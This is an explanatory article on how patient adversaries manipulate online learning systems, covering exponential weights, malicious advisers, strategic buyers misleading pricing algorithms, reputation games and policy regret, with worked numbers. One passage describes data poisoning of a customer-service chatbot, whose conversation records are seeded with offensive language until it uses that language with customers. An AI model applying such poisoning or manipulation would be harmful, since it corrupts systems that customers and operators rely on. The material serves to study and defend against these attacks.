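# How patient adversaries manipulate learning systems over time

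## What does it mean to manipulate a learner over time?

Manipulating a learner over time means giving it experience that leads it to a conclusion someone else can exploit later. A learner here is any system that updates its choices or predictions from a stream of experience, such as a spam filter that retrains on last week's mail, a shop's pricing program, or a service that ranks films by what viewers report. The people who supply this experience often don't care what the system learns, but a few are patient adversaries, who accept losses or forgo gains early on in order to exploit the learner later. For example, a buyer who wants lower prices next month may refuse a fair price today, because the pricing program will record the refusal as evidence of what buyers are willing to pay.

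Most of the vocabulary for this comes from the theory of online learning, which borrows in turn from game theory.

### The learning loop

In textbook machine learning, engineers collect data, fit a model and release it, and nothing that happens afterward changes the model. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) calls this batch learning. The guarantees of batch learning rest on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Spam breaks this assumption because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Forecasts that people act on also break it. If engineers reroute network traffic based on predicted congestion, the predictions stop being true.

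In online learning, the learner works in a loop rather than a single pass. It acts, observes what follows, analyses it and acts again, making each decision before the next piece of data arrives. Each trip around the loop is a round, and the number of rounds is the horizon, written T.

How much a learner observes in each round greatly affects how it can be manipulated. An investor sees the closing price of every stock, including those they did not buy, and so can work out how any other choice would have done. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment sees only the effect of that treatment. When a learner chooses repeatedly and, like the doctor, sees only the reward of the option it chose, it faces a bandit problem, and the options are called arms. A bandit learner has to spend some rounds on arms that look inferior, because it gets no data from an arm it does not try. An adversary can also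 exploit this by spoiling the few trials of a good arm, after which the learner may seldom go back to it.

### Regret

No rule can promise good results against arbitrary opposition, since the opposition may make every option bad. The theory promises something relative instead. Regret measures how much worse the learner did than the best single action against the same recorded sequence of outcomes:

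regret = (the learner's total loss over T rounds) − (the smallest total loss of any one action over the same T rounds)

If regret is sublinear, average regret per round approaches zero as T grows, whereas if it is linear, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round.

The obvious rule, picking the option with the best record so far, fails this test. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. An adversary who can predict each choice gives it a payoff of zero and every other option a payoff of one. The learner earns nothing, while some fixed option earns at least half of what was available. The same argument applies to every deterministic rule, so a learner facing an adversary has to randomise.

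### Exponential weights

The standard way to randomise is exponential weights, which also goes by the names multiplicative weights and Hedge. It runs as follows.

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probability in proportion to its weight.
3. When the losses of the round come in, shrink the weight of each option according to its loss. An option with no loss keeps its weight, and one with the full loss has its weight multiplied by a fixed factor below one.
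4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

The options can also be advisers, called "experts" in the literature, who each make a prediction, and the learner decides whom to follow. Weighted majority, an older deterministic version for yes-or-no predictions, picks the answer whose advisers have more total weight. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only one loss per round, so algorithms substitute estimates for the missing losses and then run the same steps.

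Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove the basic guarantee for a learner with n advisers, the best of whom errs m times. Weighted majority cuts an adviser's weight by a fraction η (at most one half) each time that adviser is wrong. The total weight starts at n. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − η/2. The total also cannot fall below the best adviser's weight, which is (1 − η)^m. Together, these bounds limit the learner's errors to at most 2(1 + η)m + (2 ln n)/η. Following an adviser chosen at random in proportion to weight removes the leading factor of 2.

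The size of the cut is the learning rate. With a rate tuned to the number of rounds, T, the average regret of exponential weights is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where k is the number of options and payoffs run from 0 to h. With two advisers and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes fewer than two more errors per hundred rounds than the better adviser.

The proof assumes nothing about where the events come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary reads the learner's current weights and chooses events based on them. The proof does assume that losses stay within a fixed range, and a patient adversary can gain a lot by exploiting that assumption.

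### Two advisers

Suppose a learner follows whichever of two advisers has more weight, and halves an adviser's weight after each error. The advisers start with equal weight. Over 100 rounds, adviser A is always right and adviser B errs 10 times, so A ends with 1,024 times B's weight. A can then be wrong ten times, with B right each time, before their weights are equal, and the learner follows A in all ten rounds. A learner that chose at random in proportion to weight would hardly do better, since it would follow A in about 9.2 of those rounds on average.

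Now let the stakes rise. The first hundred rounds carry a dollar each and the last ten carry $1,000 each.

| | Errors in 110 rounds | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 10 | $10,000 |
| Adviser B | 10 | $10 |
| Learner that follows the heavier adviser | 10 or 11 | $10,000 or $10,001 |

(The uncertain eleventh error is B's first, when the weights are still equal and the learner has to break a tie.)

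Measured by errors, the learner has done about as well as anyone could ask. Its regret is zero or one, and the bound of Arora, Hazan and Kale would have allowed it about 33 errors. But it has lost nearly a thousand times as much money as it would have by following B's advice. A earned the learner's trust by telling the truth when little money was at stake, and used that trust to lie when there was more to gain. A bound on errors counts every round equally, so it doesn't reflect the difference in stakes.

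A designer can fix this weakness by making the penalty depend on the stake. Suppose the learner chooses at random and halves an adviser's weight for every $1,000 its advice loses, with smaller losses in proportion. B's ten cheap errors then leave B with more than 99 per cent of A's weight, so A's good record gives it almost no advantage. A's first expensive lie halves its weight, and the learner's expected loss over the last ten rounds drops to about $1,270. But the designer has to know the largest stake, h, beforehand, and the learner learns almost nothing from the cheap rounds. The general guarantee also weakens, because it scales with h. Over 110 rounds with stakes of up to $1,000, it allows a regret of about $17,500, although only $10,100 is at stake in the whole game.

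### Adversaries that react

A could write down its plan of a hundred true reports followed by ten false ones before the first round, without observing the learner. An adversary that fixes its moves in advance is called oblivious, while an adaptive adversary reacts to what the learner has done. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) formally defines the difference by what determines the learner's loss in a given round, which is only the action in that round if the adversary is oblivious, but may include every action so far if it is adaptive. Memory-bounded adversaries fall in between, because their reaction depends only on the learner's last m actions. A penalty for switching actions is a mild case, with m equal to 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) considers five types of adversary, from oblivious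 to fully adaptive.

An adversary can adapt to a learner without being hostile. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes shoppers who buy a new product at a discount, grow to like it and later pay full price, and bidders who change their habits as they get used to an auction in which an algorithm adjusts the reserve price. In both cases, the learner's choices affect what it faces next. Regret is then less meaningful, because it scores alternatives on a record that would have been different if the learner had chosen them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari instead propose policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted.

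For a learner with two advisers, we can calculate fairly exactly how much an adversary gains by reacting. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) pairs an honest adviser, who is right with probability μ in each round, with a malicious one who knows the true outcome, the honest adviser's accuracy and the learner's rule. Every round has the same stakes. If the malicious adviser must choose all its reports before the first round, lying every time does as much damage as any other plan, up to a vanishing fraction, so planning some honest reports gives it no lasting advantage. The learner comes to give the malicious adviser almost no weight and ends up with the honest adviser's error rate, 1 − μ.

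A malicious adviser that reacts can do more harm by mixing truth and lies. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple policy of this kind. The adviser lies when its share of the total weight is at its starting level. After a lie lowers that share, it tells the truth until the honest adviser errs, which restores the share, and then it lies again. If the honest adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the learner halves an adviser's weight after each error, the malicious adviser's share moves between a half and a third, and the learner's average loss rises from 20 to about 22.7 errors per hundred rounds. The best policy may do more harm, but the paper proves that the average loss cannot exceed 1 − μ², where μ is the honest adviser's accuracy, or 36 errors per hundred rounds here. Etesami and colleagues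 show that a computer can find the best policy in time that grows with the cube of the number of rounds.

The extra harm grows linearly with T only if the learner's step size stays constant. Bayraktar and colleagues also consider a learner whose step shrinks over time, so that an error in round t multiplies an adviser's weight by e to the power −√(8 ln 2 / t). An error in round 100 then reduces the weight by about a fifth, and an error in round 10,000 by about 2 per cent. Against this learner, the malicious adviser gains nothing in the long run, and the average returns to 20 per hundred.

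This defence is proved only for level stakes, and it makes the trick with rising stakes more effective. Suppose B's ten errors fall evenly over the first hundred rounds. With the shrinking step, A can then lie about sixteen times before B catches up, compared with ten under halving. A gained its lead in early rounds, when each error still reduced trust sharply, and the slower learning that protects against noise also makes that lead take longer to erase.

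### What the adversary controls

Adversaries differ in what they can touch, and the learner's guarantees fail in different ways accordingly.

In a game, the adversary controls its own moves. Examples are the refusing buyer and a bidder facing an automated auction. The learner's records are accurate here, since its opponent really did refuse the price and went without the goods as a result. But the adversary has changed the history itself, so low regret does not protect the learner. Hartline reviews results in which an opponent earns more from low-regret learners than any fixed strategy would bring. This gain disappears against learners with low swap regret, a stricter measure.

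In other settings, the adversary tampers with the rewards the learner sees. For example, an intruder might edit the click counts that a program uses to choose advertisements. The users behave as usual, but the program learns from false counts, so it can have low regret on those counts while performing badly on the real clicks. The natural measure of such an attack is the total amount by which it must change the rewards.

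Control over training data is broader, since it covers the examples as well as their scores. Anyone who can send mail to a filter that retrains on its inbox has some of this control. The law firm Baker Botts, summarising guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a chatbot to illustrate what security researchers call data poisoning. Someone slips many instances of offensive language into the conversation records, and the bot learns to treat it as ordinary speech and uses it with customers.

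Finally, an adversary may control how many parties it appears to be. Etesami and colleagues mention film sites such as IMDb and Netflix, where every user is in effect an adviser. One person with fifty accounts (called sybils) has fifty starting weights. An adversary often has several of these powers at once, as when a fake account also supplies poisoned data.

### The long game and the one-off attack

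In a long game, the adversary gives something up early, the learner reaches a different conclusion because of it, and the adversary later exploits that conclusion. Adviser A's strategy had all three parts. For a hundred rounds it passed up the chance to mislead, the learner's weights reached a ratio of 1,024 to 1, and the adviser then told ten damaging lies.

The best-known attacks on machine learning do not involve any learning by the model. NIST illustrates its work on the subject with stray road markings that lead a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. This is an evasion attack, which alters the input to a finished model. The model itself is unchanged, so the car drives properly again once the markings are removed. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by when they occur in the system's life cycle, which it takes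 from the OECD and which runs from design and training through to deployment. Training and deployment are clearly separate for a batch model, but a learner that never stops learning is never finished, and any input it receives in use is also training material.

Some cases are borderline. A spammer who rewords messages every morning to get past yesterday's filter is adaptive but not patient, because each message is meant to succeed that day and none is sacrificed for a later gain. Someone who poisons a data set that engineers will use once has changed the system's conclusion in order to exploit it, but a single learning step leaves little room for patience. If the engineers retrain every week, the same person can add a little bad data each time, so that each new model accepts slightly more than the last.

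## When does it pay to lose now and gain later?

Sacrificing early gains makes sense for a patient adversary only if enough rounds remain and the adversary cares enough about them. Economists analyzed this tradeoff in the early 1980s for firms that start costly price wars to deter competitors. Thirty years later, computer scientists encountered the same tradeoff in online advertising, where programs learn what to charge from how buyers respond.

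### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten posed the original puzzle. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one town after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter, and if it enters, the store either shares the market or fights a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where a is more than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

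| | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, store shares | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if everyone knows these payoffs, fighting in the first few towns doesn't work as a warning to the rest, even though it looks sensible. In the last town, the store has nobody left to warn, so it shares. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the store shares in the second-last town too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

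Kreps and Wilson change the model so that the competitors think there is a small chance the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store can imitate that kind of store by fighting, and the competitors update their estimate by Bayes' rule after each fight. If the store shares the market even once, they know from then on that it is ordinary.

Suppose b is 1/2 and the competitors start with a one-in-ten suspicion. They stay out until three towns are left, however many there were at the start. In the third-last town the competitor enters, and an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. Observers therefore expect a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. If they see one, their suspicion rises to 0.1/0.4, or one in four, which leaves the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. Even with a starting suspicion of one in a thousand, competitors stay out while more than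 ten towns remain.

The competitors here know the payoffs and know that an ordinary store has every reason to pretend. They still do best by staying out, because the store benefits from keeping up the pretence. So a learner can reason perfectly and still be trained in this way.

In this model the ordinary store seldom has to fight, because its readiness to fight is enough to deter most competitors. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, let the competitors differ in what else they could do with their money. Some find a town so attractive that they enter even though they expect a price war, and the store then loses money fighting them to keep its reputation. They find that the store will accept larger losses when more towns remain and when it puts more weight on the future.

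That weight is the discount factor, γ. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values each round at 90 per cent of the round before. A fight costs the store 1 today and can bring at most a in each later town, so the later gains together are worth at most aγ/(1 − γ) today. If γ is below 1/(a + 1), the loss is larger than any possible gain. Kreps and Wilson find that below this threshold an ordinary store shares the first time anyone enters. If a is 2, the threshold is one third.

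### A bound on the cost

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a similar result that applies far beyond chain stores. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and have seen all earlier play. The opponents assign a positive probability, q, to the possibility that the long-lived player is committed to one particular action, the one it would most like to be bound to. As the long-lived player's discount factor approaches 1, its average payoff in any equilibrium is at least what it would have earned by publicly binding itself to that action, minus an amount that shrinks to zero.

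The proof counts surprises. An opponent that thinks the action likely enough, say with a probability above s, responds as the long-lived player wants. If an opponent put the probability at s or less and then the action comes, Bayes' rule multiplies the suspicion of commitment by at least 1/s. The suspicion cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most k = ln q / ln s such surprises. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the resulting guarantee as a formula, which in the notation used here is

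average payoff ≥ γ^k × (payoff under commitment) + (1 − γ^k) × (worst payoff)

In the chain store with b = 1/2 and a one-in-ten suspicion, s is 1/2 and three surprises are enough. If a is 2, the most the store can earn per town is 2, and the guarantee is 1.57 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 1.91 at 0.99. At a discount factor of 0.5, the guarantee falls to −0.63, which is worthless because the store can get zero by always sharing.

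The bound depends on opponents being able to see how a player behaves. A shop can't earn a name for good service among customers who never come in, and Levine and Fudenberg weaken the result for games where opponents can't tell some strategies apart. The bound also depends on each opponent playing only once. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* gives a bound for two long-lived players, which is generally lower because an opponent who will play again has more to consider than today's best response. Kreps and Wilson analyse a case in which a single competitor keeps coming back and may itself enjoy price wars. Both sides then fight at a loss, each hoping that the other will give in first.

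Some reputations also fade over time. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, discusses the bound alongside a later result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, in which opponents see the long-lived player's actions only through noise and eventually work out who they are facing. The bound still holds, because a player who discounts future payoffs may have collected most of its gains by then.

### Teaching a seller the wrong price

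An advertising exchange auctions the space on a web page as the page loads, and often only one advertiser bids. The auction then amounts to a posted price, which the advertiser accepts or rejects. The seller's program learns from these decisions, and the same advertiser may return thousands of times a day.

Suppose a buyer values every good at 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and meets the same seller for 100 rounds. The seller chooses its first three prices by binary search, starting at 0.5 and moving up after an acceptance and down after a refusal. For the other 97 rounds, it posts the highest price the buyer has accepted, or stops selling if the buyer refused all three offers. In each round that the buyer buys, its surplus is 0.9 minus the price.

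| The buyer's answers | Price for the last 97 rounds | Surplus if all rounds count equally | Surplus if each round counts half as much as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 (the truth) | 0.875 | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| Accepts 0.5 and 0.75, refuses 0.875 | 0.75 | 15.1 | 0.51 |
| Accepts 0.5, refuses 0.75, accepts 0.625 | 0.625 | 27.4 | 0.54 |
| Accepts 0.5, refuses 0.75 and 0.625 | 0.5 | 39.2 | 0.50 |
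| Refuses 0.5, accepts 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.375 | 52.1 | 0.59 |
| Refuses 0.5, accepts 0.25, refuses 0.375 | 0.25 | 63.7 | 0.49 |
| Refuses 0.5 and 0.25, accepts 0.125 | 0.125 | 76.0 | 0.39 |

A buyer that counts all rounds equally should refuse the first two offers. It gives up 1.05 by doing so but ends up with about 76, instead of the 3 it would have earned by responding truthfully. The seller's revenue drops from 87 to 12.25.

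The seller has done very well by the usual measure, regret. If this buyer refuses everything above 0.125, the best fixed price against its answers was 0.125, which would have brought in 12.50 over the 100 rounds. The seller made 0.25 less than that, so its regret is 0.25. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that low regret helps the deceiver, because an algorithm with less regret settles on the false price sooner.

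Policy regret doesn't help here. It accounts for an adversary's reactions, but a buyer that refuses every price above 0.125 doesn't react to earlier prices, so policy regret and ordinary regret are the same. The buyer chose this strategy before the first round, in response to the seller's choice of algorithm.

Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller with one that faced an honest buyer:

strategic regret = (revenue over T rounds from the best fixed price, if the buyer answers truthfully) − (the seller's revenue when the buyer plays its best strategy against the seller's algorithm)

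The honest buyer is the right comparison because a buyer has no reason to lie to a seller that never changes its price. In the example, the best fixed price is 0.9, which would earn 90, so the seller's strategic regret is 77.75. The definition assumes that the seller announces its algorithm and sticks to it, and that the buyer works out the best reply.

Amin and colleagues also prove that for every pricing algorithm, there is some buyer value at which strategic regret is at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the sum of the buyer's discount weights over all T rounds. T_γ measures how far ahead the buyer effectively looks. If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T, so at that value the seller loses at least 1/12 per round on average, no matter how many rounds are played.

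A buyer can always copy the answers of a buyer with a different value. Suppose an algorithm extracts nearly everything from a buyer whose value is 0.5. It must then sell to that buyer in nearly every round, at an average price of no more than 0.5. A buyer whose value is 1 can give the same answers and keep about 0.5 per round, so the seller loses about half of what this buyer would pay. To prevent that, the seller would have to sell less to the first buyer and lose revenue from that buyer.

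The seller can easily learn what the goods are worth to the buyer by picking every price at random, regardless of the buyer's earlier answers. The buyer then gains nothing by lying, so the seller soon has a good estimate. But the seller cannot use that estimate to set prices for the same buyer, because a buyer that expected this would have lied.

### Making refusal expensive

The buyer in the table's last column values each round half as much as the one before. For this buyer, the most drastic lie earns less than the truth, because the low prices come too late. But telling the truth is still not the buyer's best plan. Refusing 0.5 and then accepting 0.25 and 0.375 earns the buyer 0.59, compared with 0.49 for telling the truth, and leaves the seller with 37 of a possible 90.

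A seller that uses binary search fails to exploit the buyer's impatience, because one refusal lowers every price that follows. Such a seller is consistent, meaning that it never again goes above a price the buyer refused or below one the buyer accepted. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) shows that every consistent seller that doesn't know the number of rounds in advance has linear strategic regret for some buyer value, however steeply the buyer discounts. A few lies cost the buyer a fixed amount but lower the price in all the remaining rounds.

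The simplest remedy from Amin and colleagues starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal and keeps it the same after an acceptance. For 100 rounds, their formula sets the cut at one eleventh. The impatient buyer then refuses 1, 0.91 and 0.83, lying only in the last refusal, and pays 0.75 from then on. The seller earns about 73 instead of 37. A buyer that counts all rounds equally would refuse 23 times and then pay 0.11, leaving the seller with less than 9. In general, this rule keeps strategic regret within a constant times T_γ√T, where T_γ is the buyer's effective horizon. This bound is sublinear only if T_γ grows more slowly than √T.

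If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller has to estimate which price earns the most. Amin and colleagues propose pricing in phases, each twice as long as the last. At the start of a phase, the seller offers every price on a list the same number of times. For the rest of the phase, it posts whichever price earned the most in those trials. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because the seller ignores its answers then. It may want to lie during the trials, but then it has to turn down many good offers. With ten prices and a typical setting, a phase of 1,024 rounds begins with 32 trials of each price, or 320 rounds. The seller would need fewer trials to get an accurate estimate from an honest buyer. If T_γ grows like T^c for some c below 1, strategic regret grows roughly like T^√c, while the lower bound is T^c. If c is one quarter, for example, regret grows roughly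 like √T, while the lower bound is the fourth root of T.

The proof assumes that the chance of a sale changes smoothly with the price. Otherwise two nearly equal prices could bring in very different revenue, and the buyer could push the seller from one to the other at almost no cost to itself.

The seller can do much better when the buyer's value is fixed. For truthful buyers, Kleinberg and Leighton found a pricing rule whose regret grows only like log log T, and proved that no rule's regret can grow more slowly. Drutsa's algorithms match that rate against strategic buyers who discount future gains geometrically.

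1. Starting from the last accepted price (zero at first), raise the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses.
2. Repeat the refused price for a set number of rounds. A buyer that wants to lie has to go without the good in all of them.
3. Post the last accepted price for a while, ignoring the answers.
4. Return to step 1 with a much smaller step. The sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before.

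An honest buyer with a value of 0.9 soon pays 0.5, then 0.75, 0.875 and 0.898. If the buyer instead lies by refusing 0.5, the price in the next phase is 0.25 and then 0.5 again, so the lie lowers prices only briefly. The price steps shrink so fast that a million rounds contain only a few phases.

Step 2 takes longer against a more patient buyer. At a discount factor of 0.75, the standard setting repeats a refused price for 8 rounds, and Drutsa's formula bounds strategic regret at about 71 over a million rounds, out of a possible 900,000. At 0.99, the setting repeats the price for 528 rounds, and the bound rises to about 3,000. Drutsa's finer analysis allows fewer repetitions, such as 59 instead of 72 at a discount factor of 0.95.

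*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) extends the log log T rate to auctions with several bidders. Rivals make a bidder's future uncertain, so the earlier proof no longer applies. The new algorithm therefore deals with one bidder at a time and quotes the others a price so high that accepting it once would cost them more than they could later win back.

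### Reacting slowly

These pricing rules share a mechanism, which *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns into a recipe for any repeated game in which a learner moves first and an agent responds. The learner may be a seller, a security service that spreads guards over possible targets, or a classifier whose subjects adjust their data to get a better result.

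The learner first delays its reaction by basing each decision only on what happened at least D rounds ago. The agent's action in one round therefore can't affect the learner's decisions until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has discount factor γ, all the rounds from then on are together worth at most ε = γ^D/(1 − γ) to the agent. An agent that maximises its own payoff will never give up more than ε in any round to mislead the learner.

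The learner can keep every sacrifice below ε by waiting T_γ × ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, where γ is the agent's discount factor and T_γ = 1/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, this delay is 11 rounds if γ is 0.5, 153 rounds if it is 0.95 and 922 rounds if it is 0.99.

Small lies remain possible, so the learner must also tolerate slightly false answers. A buyer who can gain at most ε by lying answers as if its value were off by at most ε. Haghtalab and colleagues adjust binary search so that after an acceptance, the seller concludes only that the value is above the price minus a margin, and after a refusal, only that it is below the price plus a margin. Each answer cuts the range of possible values by a quarter instead of a half, so the search needs about 2.4 times as many questions. Algorithms for bandits with corrupted rewards address a different problem, because they usually assume that an adversary completely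 corrupts some rounds and leaves the rest unchanged.

The delay itself can increase regret. The crude method runs D copies of the learner in rotation, each handling one round in D, and can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues usually do better by working in batches. Between two questions, their seller posts a price it already believes is safely below the buyer's value, so it keeps earning while it waits. Strategic regret is then of order log T + T_γ log T_γ for a fixed value. For values that vary at random, it is √T + T_γ up to logarithmic factors, so patience adds to regret instead of multiplying it. For the classifier, they use the crude method, and regret grows by a factor of about the fourth root of T_γ.

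A learner that doesn't know how patient its opponent is can run several copies of its algorithm, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and look for an answer that the slower copies agree on. In the pricing and security problems, this increases regret by at most roughly another factor of log T.

None of these figures includes the loss from reacting late to a real change. The pricing proofs assume that the buyer's value, or the distribution it comes from, stays the same. If demand shifts every few hundred rounds, a seller that waits 922 rounds before using an answer will always base its prices on outdated information.

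### How impatient are real opponents?

Amin and colleagues defend the assumption that agents are impatient with examples from advertising. An advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its product, and a film studio has little use for advertising space long after the film has opened. Haghtalab and colleagues add that an agent may discount future gains because it could leave the game before collecting them.

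Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, doubt that this describes the largest buyers. On a site like eBay, most people take part in a few auctions at most, and only the seller takes a long view. Most companies that advertise online, however, buy through specialised agencies, which meet the same seller billions of times a day. These agencies can plan for the long run because they continue to bid for other clients after one client's campaign ends. Amin and colleagues themselves cite a study of search advertising in which Edelman and Ostrovsky found that bidders behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

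The discount factor in the theorems applies per round, so frequent dealing makes any opponent look patient. An agency that discounts money at 10 per cent a year and bids a million times a day has an effective horizon of about ten years, or 3.65 billion rounds. Under the delay formula, the seller would have to wait more than 260 years to keep the agency's lies below 0.01 per round. Over any contract of ordinary length, such a buyer hardly discounts, so the linear lower bound applies.

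The defences also assume that the adversary wants to avoid losses. A buyer stops lying when a lie costs more than it brings in, but a competitor that wants to ruin the seller's pricing may accept the loss, and discounting doesn't limit how much the competitor will sacrifice.

A seller can still learn about one buyer from the others. In the model of Kleinberg and Leighton, a new buyer arrives each round, so no buyer's answer affects its own later prices and none has a reason to lie. This works on a site with millions of separate customers, but much less well when a few agencies do most of the buying or when one buyer can come back under another name.

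## What can a learner guarantee against an opponent that reacts to its choices?

The pricing defences depend on the opponent's impatience, and they fail against an opponent that will accept any loss. Another line of theory assumes nothing about what the opponent wants, only that it reacts to a limited number of the learner's past choices. This approach requires a different measure of regret.

### Two kinds of regret

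In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives each player 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects earns about 0.2 per round, because the opponent defects in every round after the first. Its ordinary regret is zero, because defecting was the best reply to the moves the opponent made. But a learner that always cooperated would have earned 0.6 per round, or about 400,000 more over a million rounds.

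Arora and colleagues trace the problem to the formula. Let x_t be the learner's action in round t, and let the loss ℓ_t depend on all its actions so far. With sums over all T rounds, and averages over the learner's random choices if it randomises, the two measures are

ordinary regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

policy regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ ℓ_t(y, …, y)

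The last term of ordinary regret is what the learner would have lost by playing y while the opponent still reacted to the learner's real actions, which can't happen. In policy regret, the last term is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start, with the opponent reacting to y. The two measures are equal if the opponent is oblivious.

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by raising the loss of every action, which Arora and colleagues describe as "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the opponent gives every action the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this action does as badly as possible, but every alternative does equally badly on the recorded losses, so the learner's regret stays constant.

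### A grudge that never ends

No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent that reacts. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move.

With k actions, there is at least one action y that the learner plays first with probability p of at least 1/k. The opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in the first round. If the learner opened with y, every action has a loss of 1 in each later round. Otherwise, every loss stays at 0. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas always playing the same action other than y would have given a loss of 0. With two actions and a million rounds, policy regret is therefore at least about 500,000. Ordinary regret is zero, because the learner's choice in a given round never affects the loss in that round.

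The learner can't find out what it did wrong, because it loses 1 whatever it tries, just as it would if all the actions were bad. Seeing the other actions' losses doesn't help, since those are also 1.

A reacting opponent can also defeat a specific, widely used algorithm, EXP3, the standard form of exponential weights for bandit problems. Arora and colleagues consider an opponent that repeats EXP3's calculations and gives each arm a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to play it. With two arms, the expected loss per round is the sum of the squares of the two arms' probabilities, which is at least one half, so EXP3's expected loss over a million rounds is at least 500,000. If the learner had stuck to one arm, its total loss would have been on the order of 1,000, because that arm's losses would have lowered its probability in the opponent's calculations and so reduced the losses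 in later rounds.

Several papers nevertheless prove that EXP3 and similar algorithms have regret of order √T against "adaptive" adversaries. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* points out that these bounds concern ordinary regret, so they don't conflict with the impossibility theorem. The bounds also don't protect the learner here, since it can satisfy them and still lose half a million.

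### Playing in batches

If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m actions, the learner can wait until its earlier actions no longer affect the opponent. Arora and colleagues use this to convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret. Their method, mini-batching, has four steps.

1. Fix a batch length τ that is greater than m.
2. Get an action from the bandit algorithm and play it for τ rounds.
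3. Average the τ losses and give the algorithm the average, as if it were the loss from a single round.
4. Return to step 2 for the next batch.

After m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it behaves as if the learner had always played it. Only the first m rounds still reflect the previous batch. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then

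policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ batches, each counting for τ rounds. The second term allows a loss of 1 for each of the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to old actions. The third term covers any rounds left over at the end.

For standard bandit algorithms, R(J) grows like √J, so the first term grows like √(Tτ). Longer batches slow learning, but shorter ones leave the learner in transition more of the time. The best compromise is a batch length of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 batches of 100. With m = 1 and constants left out, the first two terms are then 10,000 each, compared with an ordinary regret of √T, or 1,000.

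The learner can run this method without knowing m, but then the bound grows in proportion to m, and it fails altogether if m is as large as the batch. A learner that knows m can use longer batches, and the bound then grows only with the cube root of m. With two arms and EXP3's proven constant, the formula gives these figures for a million rounds:

| Opponent's memory, m | Batch length | Bound on policy regret |
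|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 43,000 |
| 10 | 218 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,690 | 431,000 |
| 10,000 | 21,800 | 941,000 |

The learner can't lose more than 1,000,000, so the bound in the last row guarantees almost nothing, even though the opponent's memory covers only 1 per cent of the game. If memory grows in proportion to the horizon, the bound is linear in the horizon.

### Why the rate is worse

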